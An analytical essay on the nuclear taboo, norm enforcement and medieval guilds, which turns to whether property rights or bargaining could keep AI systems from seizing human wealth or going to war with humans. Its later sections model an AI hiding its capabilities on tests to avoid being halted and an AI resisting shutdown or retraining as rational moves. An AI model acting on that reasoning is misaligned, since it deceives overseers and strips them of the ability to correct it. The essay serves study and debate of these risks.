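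When China attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, it had no nuclear weapons and the United States had about 300. Chinese generals had argued in August that an atomic bomb on the battlefield would hurt both sides, and that world opinion would make the Americans "think twice". So they gave some weight to a norm, or at least to the trouble breaking it would cause. But on 6 October Marshal Lin Biao warned his colleagues that the Americans might attack China with atomic bombs. Mao Zedong halted the operation on 12 October, after Stalin withdrew a promise of air support. The next day the leadership decided to go ahead, on the understanding that Soviet aircraft would protect Chinese territory but not, at first, the troops in Korea.

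Avey takes this to mean that Mao wanted protection from nuclear attack, since aircraft over Shanghai would not help soldiers in Korea. The aircraft would have been just as useful against ordinary bombing, so the inference is uncertain. But China later sent nuclear specialists to the front and dug deep shelters against atomic bombs, which suggests it was not counting on American restraint. It attacked mainly because it feared an American army on its border, and it accepted the nuclear risk.

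**Egypt and Syria, 1973.** Paul cites one estimate that Israel had 20 to 25 nuclear weapons by 1973, and Egyptian leaders knew about the programme. On 6 October Egypt sent troops across the Suez Canal to retake part of the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. General Gamasy, who helped plan the attack, and Tahseen Basheer, a former government spokesman, told Paul that Egypt had expected Israel not to use its nuclear weapons as long as the fighting stayed outside Israel's pre-1967 territory.

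This is good evidence that Egypt counted on Israel not using the bomb, but not that it counted on a taboo. The Egyptians seem to have thought that Israel would use it to save Tel Aviv. One military official later recalled "some gambling that Israel would not go nuclear unless we crossed their borders". Egypt also took precautions it would not have needed against an enemy that would never use the bomb. President Sadat sent word to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, that Egypt did not intend to widen the war, and expected the Americans to restrain Israel. Murhaf Jouejati, who spoke to Syrian officials, says that Syria halted its advance on 7 October partly to show Israel that it would go no further.

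Egypt also lacked the means to do much more. General Shazly, its chief of staff, wrote that his forces could cross the canal and destroy the Israeli fortifications, but would then have to dig in. Egypt's reasons for attacking had little to do with nuclear weapons. The occupation was humiliating and expensive, diplomacy had stalled, and American arms deliveries were making Israel stronger every year.

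**Argentina, 1982.** Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which had nuclear weapons, on 2 April 1982. Paul reports from interviews in Buenos Aires that the junta had considered the possibility of a British nuclear strike and judged it highly improbable, because Britain would face the world's anger for breaking the taboo. During the war, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission said publicly that he did not think a nuclear state would use such weapons against a country without them. Of the three attackers, Argentina most clearly relied on the norm itself.

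Even here the norm was probably not decisive. Avey's *Additional Cases* stresses that the junta did not expect Britain to fight. Its diplomats had predicted sanctions and a break in relations, and Britain had decided to withdraw its only regular naval ship from the area. The junta therefore had little need to count on British restraint in a war. The testimony is also open to doubt, because the interviews took place eight years later and the official who spoke during the war had good reason to sound unafraid.

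It is also unclear how reluctant the British were to use nuclear weapons. Michael Quinlan, a former defence official, recalled that Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, would have been prepared to consider them if Britain had lost an aircraft carrier. Lawrence Freedman, who wrote the official history, found no record that the government had considered using them. If Quinlan was right, and the junta's pilots had sunk a carrier, the junta might have been wrong to count on British restraint.

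### Who is strong enough to worry

Avey proposes a way to tell whether states that attack nuclear powers trust the taboo or expect their enemy to weigh costs and benefits. If attackers relied on the taboo alone, their military strength should not affect their willingness to attack. If they expected their enemy to weigh costs and benefits, strong attackers would have to be more careful than weak ones, because their greater threat gives the nuclear state more reason to use the bomb. Avey finds that most wars against nuclear states involve much weaker opponents. The Soviet Union had the conventional strength to defeat American forces in Europe in 1948, but it kept its blockade of Berlin carefully limited and eventually gave way.

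The pattern supports Avey, but it could also arise because most nuclear states have strong conventional forces, which would make most of their enemies weaker whatever anyone believes about taboos. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Avey's Soviet and Chinese cases also come from the early Cold War, before norms about nuclear use had settled. Those cases therefore cannot show whether later attackers relied on the norms. The Falklands case does offer evidence on this question, and it has the most explicit talk of the taboo.

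The more an attacker stands to gain, the less sure it needs to be that its opponent won't retaliate with nuclear weapons. In the previous section's example, an attacker that stood to gain only 2, and to lose 400 from nuclear retaliation, had to hold back even if retaliation was very unlikely. If the same attack is worth 100, because the attacker finds its present situation intolerable, it should hold back only if the chance of retaliation is above 100/500, or one in five. China in 1950 and Egypt in 1973 were closer to the second case. They badly wanted what they were fighting for, so they could attack without being very sure that their enemy's inhibition would hold.

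### What an inhibition costs its holder

An inhibition protects other people from its holder, but it does not protect the holder and may expose the holder to attack. Suppose that using a nuclear weapon would do a state 5 units of harm by damaging its reputation and setting a precedent. Without any inhibition, the state will use the weapon whenever doing so is worth more than 5 units. If its leaders' revulsion adds another 4, they will use it only when doing so is worth more than 9.

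The inhibition protects a neighbour that the state could otherwise conquer with a nuclear strike worth 7 to it. But it also lets an enemy seize an island or a strip of desert worth 7 to the state without provoking a nuclear reply, which the enemy could not safely have done before. An attack on the state's survival, worth perhaps 50, would still bring a nuclear reply. Egypt thought Israel was in roughly this position. The Egyptians could not have known how much of Israel's restraint came from revulsion and how much from prudence, but only the total matters to an attacker.

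A state that is reluctant to use a weapon loses deterrence only if its enemies know about that reluctance, so it has a reason to keep them guessing. At a cabinet meeting on 16 April 1982, Thatcher said Britain had no intention of attacking the Argentine mainland, but that there might be some military advantage if the Argentines feared it would. She was discussing Vulcan bombers, which the public associated with nuclear weapons, although Britain was preparing them for conventional raids. A state that publicly promises never to use nuclear weapons first, as China did in 1964, gives up some of this advantage to frighten its neighbours less.

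An inhibited state can still defend itself with conventional forces, as Israel did when it drove the Egyptians back in 1973 and Britain did when it retook the Falklands in ten weeks. The inhibition matters more when a state's conventional forces are weak, or when a conflict is too small to justify a large response. Paul suggests that the nuclear taboo may encourage low-level attacks, such as the raids in Indian Kashmir that he attributes to Pakistan, because the attackers can be fairly sure the reply will not be nuclear.

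The opposite danger is that an overconfident attacker mistakes a limited inhibition for an absolute one and pushes past the point where it holds. During the 1973 war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, considered a nuclear threat or demonstration before Prime Minister Golda Meir and others ruled out nuclear strikes. Egypt kept to a limited war, but it may have come closer to provoking a nuclear response than its planners believed.

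### The two norms up to 2026

Governments have broken the norm against chemical weapons repeatedly. Iraq gassed Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Within days of the attack, the United States had reached the same conclusion and fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Syria and Russia both denied the charges. The denials suggest that governments still have something to lose by using chemical weapons openly, but they are poor evidence that the norm holds governments back from using them.

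Paul warned in 1995 that if a state broke the nuclear taboo and suffered no harm from it, the taboo would weaken. Nobody has yet broken it in war, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences has described non-use as one of several nuclear norms under stress, as more nuclear powers become involved in overlapping rivalries. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, though it limited how many weapons each side deployed and did not regulate their use.

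Ukraine attacked the territory of a nuclear-armed state in August 2024, when it sent troops into Russia's Kursk region despite years of Russian nuclear warnings. It held part of the region for months. That November Russia broadened the conditions under which its doctrine allows nuclear use, but it did not use nuclear weapons. The Ukrainians may have judged that Russia would not risk its standing with China and India, or a Western military response, over a border district. They had also been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than two years, so they had far less to lose from provoking Russia than a country at peace would.

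## Whether attackers hold back to protect a norm they depend on

Americans who opposed a nuclear strike in the survey experiments mostly feared that it would set a precedent for other states. Their reason was the precedent effect, which can restrain even an attacker without feelings if that attacker depends on the norm its attack would weaken. Some writers therefore hope that this effect could protect humans from AI systems that did not care about them.

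### What a violation costs the violator

Suppose a norm gives a player 1 point in every round in which others keep it, and a point in the next round is worth w = 0.9 points now. From the next round onwards, the norm is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which equals 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9 points. A violation that gains 3 points once and is certain to destroy the norm would leave the player 6 points worse off. If the violation destroys the norm only with probability k, the expected loss of future points is 9k, so the player can expect a net gain when k is below 1/3.

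The norm is worth much less to a player who doubts it will last. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each round that somebody else will destroy it. Its future value then falls to 0.72/(1 − 0.72), or about 2.6, because 0.9 × 0.8 is 0.72. The player should then take the 3 points even if doing so is certain to end the norm.

### How one violation can spread

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how a single violation can have large consequences. Members of a large group are paired at random in each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot recognise one another, and they know only what has happened to them. Each member holds back until a partner attacks, then attacks every later partner. Nobody can identify the original violator, but it still suffers because more and more of its partners attack.

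In a group of 1,000, the violator and the victim are both attacking after the first violation. Each finds a new victim in the next round, so the number of attackers grows to four, and then eight. Ten rounds after the violation, about 64 per cent of the group is attacking. With the payoffs from the opening section, the violator gets 4 instead of 3 from a partner who still holds back, but 1 instead of 3 from a partner who attacks. The violation is unprofitable if w is at least about 0.89. In a group of a million, the collapse takes only ten rounds longer, and w has to be nearly 0.95 to make the violation unprofitable.

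Under this rule a single mistake would also start a collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, found that a group can recover from rare mistakes if it occasionally restarts cooperation at a public signal. Another difficulty is that a very patient victim might keep holding back to slow the collapse. Ellison solves this by making the punishment milder, just severe enough to deter the first attack. Once others have started attacking, joining them is then the better choice.

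People who always attack are a bigger problem. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, reports that if each player has even a small, independent chance of being one, restraint almost disappears in a large enough group of strangers, however patient the rest are. Under Kandori's rule, if ten people in 1,000 always attack, an eleventh attacker makes the norm collapse only about a seventh of a round sooner. The others will soon lose the norm whatever they do, so they have little reason to protect it.

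If any two players rarely meet, recognising one another does not solve this problem, but gossip can. Players who tell each other about past partners can single out violators and keep cooperating with everyone else. But this works through retaliation, in which only the violator suffers and the norm survives.

The precedent effect should therefore be strongest among a few highly visible actors, each of whom could plausibly destroy the norm alone. Nuclear-armed states fit that description much better than soldiers or traders do.

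### Victims whom others do not identify with

In Kandori's model, a violator's victims go on to attack everyone, so the violator cannot choose which part of the norm it damages. A real violator can often pick victims whom other people regard as different from themselves. Suppose a violation would end the norm with probability 0.6 if every onlooker thought they could be next, and that this probability falls in proportion to the share who think so. In the example above, the violation benefits the violator if fewer than five in nine onlookers think they could be next.

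A medieval ruler who robbed a foreign merchant, or let the locals rob him, would lose that merchant's future taxes but might keep everybody else's. Attacks could also be limited to one group of merchants. When Pisans attacked the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in 1162, and Venetians did so in 1171, other Italian merchants were not harmed. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that rulers could credibly promise safety only after merchants had formed guilds that let them act together.

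The model in Greif's chapter *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* shows why one merchant's anger was not enough. Suppose trade with n merchants is worth n(200 − n) a year, which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants, or 100 each. The city keeps 5 per cent of this after its costs. If it fails to protect a merchant, it saves 10 per cent of his trade, which is 10. But because trade is at its peak, losing one merchant reduces the total by only 1 a year. With w at 0.9, the city compares the following amounts.

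| Who stays away after the city cheats one merchant | City saves now | City loses later |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 10 | 0.45 |
| The victim and two friends | 10 | 4 |
| All 100 merchants | 10 | 4,500 |

Even cheating every merchant would save the city only 1,000, so a full boycott would deter that too. But a boycott is hard to keep up, because as merchants leave, those who remain become more valuable to the city, which then has good reason to treat them well. Greif concludes that a guild had to be able to punish members who traded during a boycott.

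The best evidence comes from Bruges. German merchants complained of constant abuse in the city, and in 1280 they moved their trade to Aardenburg along with most of the other foreigners. Bruges made a new agreement two years later. It then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but kept ignoring its promises to the Germans, whose local association had no power over merchants outside the city. In 1284 the German towns boycotted Norway, and when Bremen refused to join, they shut its merchants out of their trading stations abroad. After the Germans alone boycotted Bruges from 1307 to 1309, the city kept its agreements with them, and trade grew for about fifty years.

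Dessi and Ogilvie (2003), in *Social Capital and Collusion*, dispute this picture of the guilds. Most guilds were local monopolies that never traded abroad, and guilds often caused the violence from which merchants needed protection. Rivals also broke boycotts. When the Pisans stopped trading with Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians carried on. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, accept that guilds helped trade grow, but argue that they needed to restrict their membership and did not need to police it.

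These objections weaken the claim that guilds made trade safer overall. They matter less for the comparison within Bruges, where the city treated organised and disorganised foreigners differently after the same boycott. The theory predicts failures like that of the Pisan boycott when onlookers do not see an attack on another group as a threat to their own. Bruges began to treat the Germans well because they had become able to retaliate, not because it feared for a norm that protected everybody.

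### Shared law instead of shared values

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson made a related argument about AI, against people who thought the main task was to give future machines the right values. He argued that someone choosing a country to retire to would worry less about the inhabitants' values than about whether the law protected her from theft and violence. Humans will be in a similar position once machines are far more capable than humans. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live on their savings if the machines respect their property. Hanson thought humans should therefore want machines to keep the peace with them under the same law that machines use among themselves.

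He relied on the precedent effect more explicitly in a later blog post, *Chalmers Reply #2*. He proposed strongly enforcing retirement and bequest contracts, which would let older generations save for later life and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. If such contracts were deeply embedded in legal practice, he argued, later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling the contracts their own society depended on.

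Hanson's argument has a serious gap, because the precedent effect discourages breaking a rule but not lawfully changing it in a way that hurts only one group. A reader commented that AI systems could ruin humans without breaking any contract. In the reader's examples, hyperinflation would wipe out old savings, and a huge majority of AI voters might decide to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to work well in a future full of AI, but they admit that the ease of copying AI voters could break the system unless institutions change.

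Katja Grace, who writes about the risks of AI, was at first sceptical of Hanson's claim but then developed it. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. A majority could still turn on a minority, but the plotters would have to recruit most of the law's enforcers before anyone reported them. If they succeeded, they would belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities.

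Suppose 100 agents each own 1 unit of wealth, and 51 of them rob the other 49. If the fighting destroys a fifth of all wealth, each robber ends up with about 1.57 units. But 26 of the 51 may then rob the other 25, and so on, with each robbery destroying a fifth of the remaining wealth. After the fourth robbery, the original 51 own 0.8 units each on average, less than they started with. Joining the first robbery makes sense only for agents who expect the robberies to stop soon.

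Grace saw that robbery could stop at an obvious dividing line. If the victims are clearly different from everyone else, and no comparable line divides the majority, robbing them looks like a special case. Schelling's focal points, which help enemies agree on where to stop, can also help a majority agree on whom to rob. Grace thought humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, and that separate laws for humans and machines would be terrible.

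### Giving AI systems something to lose

*The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) proposes deliberately making AI systems depend on property law by letting them earn wages, own things and make contracts. If a coalition of them then seized what humans owned, each member would have to wonder whether it would be next. There would also be less to buy, because others would stop working and investing for fear of losing everything. The AI systems' reliance on property law would therefore protect the humans who also rely on it.

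The proposal does not require AI systems to like humans or share their values. An AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips, and it might prefer that to a risky revolution. Assadi does not assume that humans would have anything to sell, so his argument does not depend on gains from trade with them. He also thinks companies would work harder on alignment, because they would recover the cost of training an AI only if it chose to give them some of its wages.

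Assadi told Daniel Filan in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP that he had in mind AI systems with persistent goals, which he did not think the models of the time had. He put the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories, so he has a professional interest in AI development continuing. That is a reason to examine the numbers he supplies himself closely, though it does not make his argument wrong.

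The more humans own, the greater the risk of later loss must be to deter AI systems from seizing it. Suppose humans own a share H of all wealth, and the AI systems seize it and divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − H). If the seizure also creates a chance k that the AI will later lose everything, its expected wealth is multiplied by (1 − k)/(1 − H). It should hold back if k is greater than H.

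If humans owned 5 per cent of all property, even a small chance of being attacked next would be enough to make an AI hold back, but if they owned 90 per cent, it would have to be almost sure of being next. Damage to the economy and the resources used in fighting would lower the chance needed in both cases. Assadi expects AI systems to end up owning most property whatever humans do, which by this calculation would make humans safer. The dangerous period would come before that, if AI systems could win a war while humans still owned nearly everything.

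### Other rules the AI systems could adopt

Assadi accepts that the fear of being next would disappear if AI systems could easily settle on a rule that left humans out. He considers three such rules, which would give property rights to a single dominant AI, to entities with a superhuman ability to coordinate, or to AI systems simply because they are AI systems.

A single AI that could defeat everyone and run an economy alone would not need to reassure anyone. Assadi thinks this would take an explosive feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Assadi gives about even odds that r has recently been above 1 in AI. But AI research has also had growing supplies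 of chips and data, and an explosion would leave no time to expand the supply of chips. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent.

That is a personal guess from data he calls extremely noisy, and he admits that property rights would do little good if the guess is wrong. He expects gradual progress partly because AI skills are so uneven. When he wrote, models that could solve olympiad mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight, and he inferred that AI systems would spend a long time working alongside humans and under their laws. But such gaps can close quickly, and his argument holds only if AI systems accumulate a good deal of property before the gaps close.

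AI systems that coordinated perfectly would not need property law, since its purpose is to solve coordination problems. Assadi doubts that AI systems could coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties have private information that they cannot safely reveal, and they cannot always bind their future selves. Two AI systems might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

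He also does not think that a large difference in skill automatically leads to robbery. Amazon coordinates people and capital in ways that an ice-cream seller on a beach may never understand, yet it does not take his property. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because the seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control, and Amazon's managers are humans who can imagine being in his place.

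AI systems might still side with one another against humans. Assadi replies that most of the ways the world could be divided into groups never lead to war, and that coalitions of humans and AI systems are at least as likely as coalitions of AI systems alone. He worries more about giving AI systems a common grievance. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the French killed. Equal rights would remove that grievance, but everyone could still tell which owners were human.

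### Alaska, Russia, the Cherokees and Tasmania

Assadi's main example is a hypothetical in which the other 49 states amend the constitution to take Alaska's wealth, which is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. He thinks the states don't do this mainly because nobody else's property would then feel safe. But Alaskans also work and own guns, and Filan, an American resident, said he saw himself in much the same position as Alaskans. The example therefore cannot show how a majority would treat owners with whom it had little in common.

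Under War Communism, their economic policy from 1918 to 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The civil war caused some of this. The Bolsheviks were also taking property from people whose work the country needed, whereas the future humans Assadi discusses might do no work at all.

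The case also shows a weakness in the precedent effect, which cannot restrain leaders who do not foresee the harm their actions will cause. Expropriation did enormous harm, but according to Trotsky, Lenin predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year.

The expropriation of Native Americans is harder for Assadi to explain. President Jefferson encouraged the Cherokees and others to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and give up the rest. Under President Jackson, the government broke its treaties and forced them to move to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers and the wars against them became more costly.

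That is a precedent effect, but it operated only among Native Americans. Assadi gives no sign that white Americans began to fear for their own farms. They had little reason to, because they could treat the Cherokees as a special case, which is the danger Grace described. The Cherokees had treaties with the federal government and had adopted a similar system of government, but this partly shared legal order did not save their land. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational, would have taken most of it through what he calls "a semi-coerced sale". Humans who received the same treatment from AI systems would survive but lose most of what they owned.

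Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which taking everything may have served the conquerors' interests. Colonists killed many of the Tasmanians in the early nineteenth century and removed the survivors to a penal colony, where most died, although some people of Tasmanian descent remain. Assadi stresses that the technological gap was enormous and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. Filan suggested that the gap between AI systems and humans would one day be as large. Assadi agreed, but he expected AI systems and humans to have shared a property system for a long time by then, so his argument depends heavily on that shared history.

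Assadi also points out that most conquerors stop well short of taking everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and Aztec royals became Spanish nobles. The Mongols reportedly planned to turn northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead. But these conquerors spared people who could pay taxes or help them govern. None of these cases shows that fear of setting a precedent led a conqueror to spare people it had no use for.

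### Hens, mice and idle owners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that AI systems would respect human property to protect a rule of law they depend on. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say a single AI may well come to dominate, but that even many AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore everybody else's. They argue that just as people who see a man take eggs from his hen don't conclude that he is a thief, AI systems could rob humans without making one another fear being robbed, especially if they could inspect each other's minds.

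They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They cannot say when or how the humans would take over, but they confidently predict that the mice would soon lose control. The example is most convincing for a world in which humans still own nearly everything, because AI systems would then have the most to gain from taking it. It is less convincing if humans own a small share and live quietly on the income.

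Drawing on Grace, Assadi answered such comparisons by arguing that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can, and already keep property law among themselves. Filan objected that animals do understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. He added that most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarians, although they expect something more capable than humans to arrive and might want to set it a good example. Assadi replied that animals do not respect each other's lives either, but said he might have to rethink his own diet. This is weak evidence about AI systems, but it suggests that even people who have thought about becoming the weaker party do not always treat weaker creatures differently.

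Filan's main objection is that AI systems could respect the property only of those who still produce something useful. They could then take property from humans, whose work would gain them nothing, while leaving useful AIs alone. A working AI would have no reason to see this as a warning.

Assadi answered that every AI must expect to become obsolete and end up as an idle owner living on its savings, in the same position as humans. A rule against idle owners would therefore threaten every AI in turn. Even if some AI systems were too advanced to fear this, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing what had happened to the humans. Filan said the strongest could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker ones could destroy the computers first, and that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap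 models for simple jobs.

Expecting to become obsolete gives an AI a reason to hold back only if obsolescence is fairly close. Suppose an AI is safe while it works, and after n rounds it retires on property that earns 1 point a round. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it (w = 0.9), this income is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ points today. If the AI would gain 3 points by robbing humans but would certainly lose its retirement income, it should hold back only if it expects to retire within 11 rounds. If the chance of losing the income is one in two, the limit falls to four rounds.

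An AI might also avoid becoming an idle owner. It could upgrade itself, or leave its property to a newer system with the same goals. The paperclip maximiser's goal would be served just as well if a more capable successor bought the paperclips. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AI systems would be easier to upgrade, because engineers can design them for it from the start.

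### The facts that would decide the matter

Much of the disagreement is about what AI systems would infer from seeing somebody rob humans, and experiments could test this on a small scale. Researchers could let AI agents trade and invest in a simulated economy, have a coalition seize one group's holdings, and see whether the other agents invest less or demand more security. If the agents reacted as strongly to attacks on humans as to attacks on other AI agents, that would support Assadi. If they reacted only to attacks on other AI agents, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If Filan's objection is right, the agents would react little to attacks on any group that had stopped producing, whether humans or old models.

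Assadi's argument also depends on facts that will become known only as AI develops. There must be many AI systems of different strengths, with none able to win alone, and older systems must keep their property after newer ones overtake them. If developers retire old models, or if each model's wealth passes to its successor, few AI systems will expect to become idle owners.

Restraint also depends on when any shift in wealth happens. If AI systems acquire most property before they could defeat humans by force, even a modest fear that their own property would be taken next might restrain them. If they could win while humans still owned nine-tenths of all property, they would have to be almost certain of losing their own next to hold back. White Americans who watched the removal of the Cherokees seem to have been nowhere near that certain that they would be next.

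## Bargaining with a rival that is becoming much stronger

Two sides can have a reason for peace even without a shared norm, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Both could do better by agreeing on roughly the division that a war would produce. Humans might hope to live safely alongside much more capable AI systems through such a bargain, but it may not last if one side will soon be strong enough to demand a better one.

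### Why rational parties fight at all

If war wastes resources, it is puzzling that sensible leaders ever fight. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to a risky and wasteful fight.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine humans and AI systems competing for resources worth 100. A war would destroy 20, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each side on average, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

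The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger, so weakness alone gets humans a bad deal but does not cause a war. If the AI's chance of winning is q, war is worth 80q to the AI and 80(1 − q) to humans, so peace always leaves them 20 more to share. An AI with a 95 per cent chance of winning would want at least 76, but it would still rather take 80 peacefully than fight.

Fearon found essentially two ways rational bargaining can fail. One is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose humans put the AI's chance of winning at 30 per cent, while the AI, which knows more, puts it at 70. Humans will give up no more than 44, and the AI will accept no less than 56. In this example, war follows whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 25 percentage points. The AI could tell humans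 how strong it is, but they couldn't rely on that because a weak AI would say the same thing.

The other failure is the commitment problem. Suppose the 100 is a yearly income, and a war this year would settle who gets it both this year and next, while destroying a fifth of the total. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have a 95 per cent chance next year. Humans can expect 128 from fighting now. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 this year and 24 next year, because by then the AI could get 76 by fighting. That adds up to only 124, so they attack now.

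The war is wasteful for both sides. If the AI could bind itself to give humans 50 next year, humans would get up to 150 and the AI would get 50, compared with the 32 it expects from war. But once the AI is strong, it will have no reason to keep that promise, and humans know this. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 80 per cent, humans could get up to 136 by waiting, and peace would be possible. The danger of war comes from how far power shifts before the sides can bargain again.

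Powell (2006) shows that shifting power can cause war even when both sides have complete information. He argues that disputes over things that cannot be divided are really commitment problems too. Rivals for a single throne could draw lots and avoid the destruction of a war if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

### Why humans and AI may bargain badly

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein argues that information failures and commitment problems are both unusually likely between humans and AI. Mohseni (2026) cites this argument and models both problems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*.

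The information problem starts with the tests developers use to find out what an AI can do. Suppose humans would halt any AI they recognised as highly capable. A capable AI then gains by appearing weak if the loss from hiding its ability is smaller than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of not being caught. If continuing is worth 10 and a test exposes the deception 30 per cent of the time, the AI will accept a loss of up to 7 to hide its ability. An AI with good intentions will do the same if it values continuing. Underperformance is therefore not evidence of bad intentions, and the tests fail when humans most need them. Mohseni recommends not basing decisions to halt an AI on capability alone.

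Mohseni illustrates the commitment problem with a case in which humans can either halt AI development after a first period or let a stronger, more independent AI emerge. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but the AI may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Mohseni therefore wants commitment devices built while humans can still halt the transition.

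Humans can slow a rival AI's growth without a war, an option that states facing a rising rival usually lack. In the example above, holding the AI's chance of winning to 80 per cent would be enough to make peace possible. However, an AI that expects humans to hold it back may act before they do.

### The game under present law

Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on AI systems of moderate power, which humans cannot reliably control but which would still take a risk by attacking humans. They argue that present law pushes humans and these systems towards conflict. The law treats an AI as its developer's property, so a company can legally delete or retrain a model whose goals differ from its own, and the police would help the company if the model resisted. The company benefits from replacing the model, but everyone shares the risk that the model will fight back.

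In the game, the humans and the AI can each attack the other or ignore it. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The table gives the payoffs in thousands, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
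| **Humans ignore the AI** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes everything that survives, that striking is better than being struck, and that a war in which both attack is the most destructive. They accept that it might instead be an assurance game or a game of chicken. For example, if the risk of failure brought the value of a surprise attack below 3, it would be an assurance game.

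Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, if it gained enough from obeying. Suppose humans may still make the AI work for them but must treat it better, which moves 1.5 of their payoff of 5 to the AI. The AI then prefers obeying, which gives it 1.5, to going to war, which gives it 1. Humans prefer the remaining 3.5 to the 3 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

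This solution is fragile. Humans must give up more than 1 and keep more than 3, so it works only if dominating a passive AI is worth more than 4 to them. At 3.999, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can end the dilemma. The AI would also have reason to doubt that the right would last, because humans would gain by revoking it.

### From attack to trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to start a war would be worthless, since the winner could destroy the courts. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. Without enforcement, each exchange is a small prisoner's dilemma, because each side would rather not provide what it promised. If a court makes whoever breaks the contract pay damages, both sides do better by keeping it.

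Each completed exchange earns each side 3 points, while a successful attack earns the attacker 5,000. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001 points from trade, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges.

That is true only if exchanges are frequent enough. If each exchange is worth w times as much as the one before it, unlimited trade is worth 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only when w is above 0.9994. At w = 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. An AI that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year would need about 86 exchanges a year. If it also thought trade had a 50 per cent chance of ending each year, it would need about 1,240. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so there may easily be enough exchanges, but an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon has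 much less reason to be patient.

The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however long it traded before attacking. A real attacker might keep its earlier profits, in which case past trade would give it no reason not to attack. Peace would then last only while future trade was worth more than an attack.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more, the result is an assurance game. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to a side, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. They suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still make AI systems work for nothing, because giving up that advantage would convincingly signal peaceful intentions.

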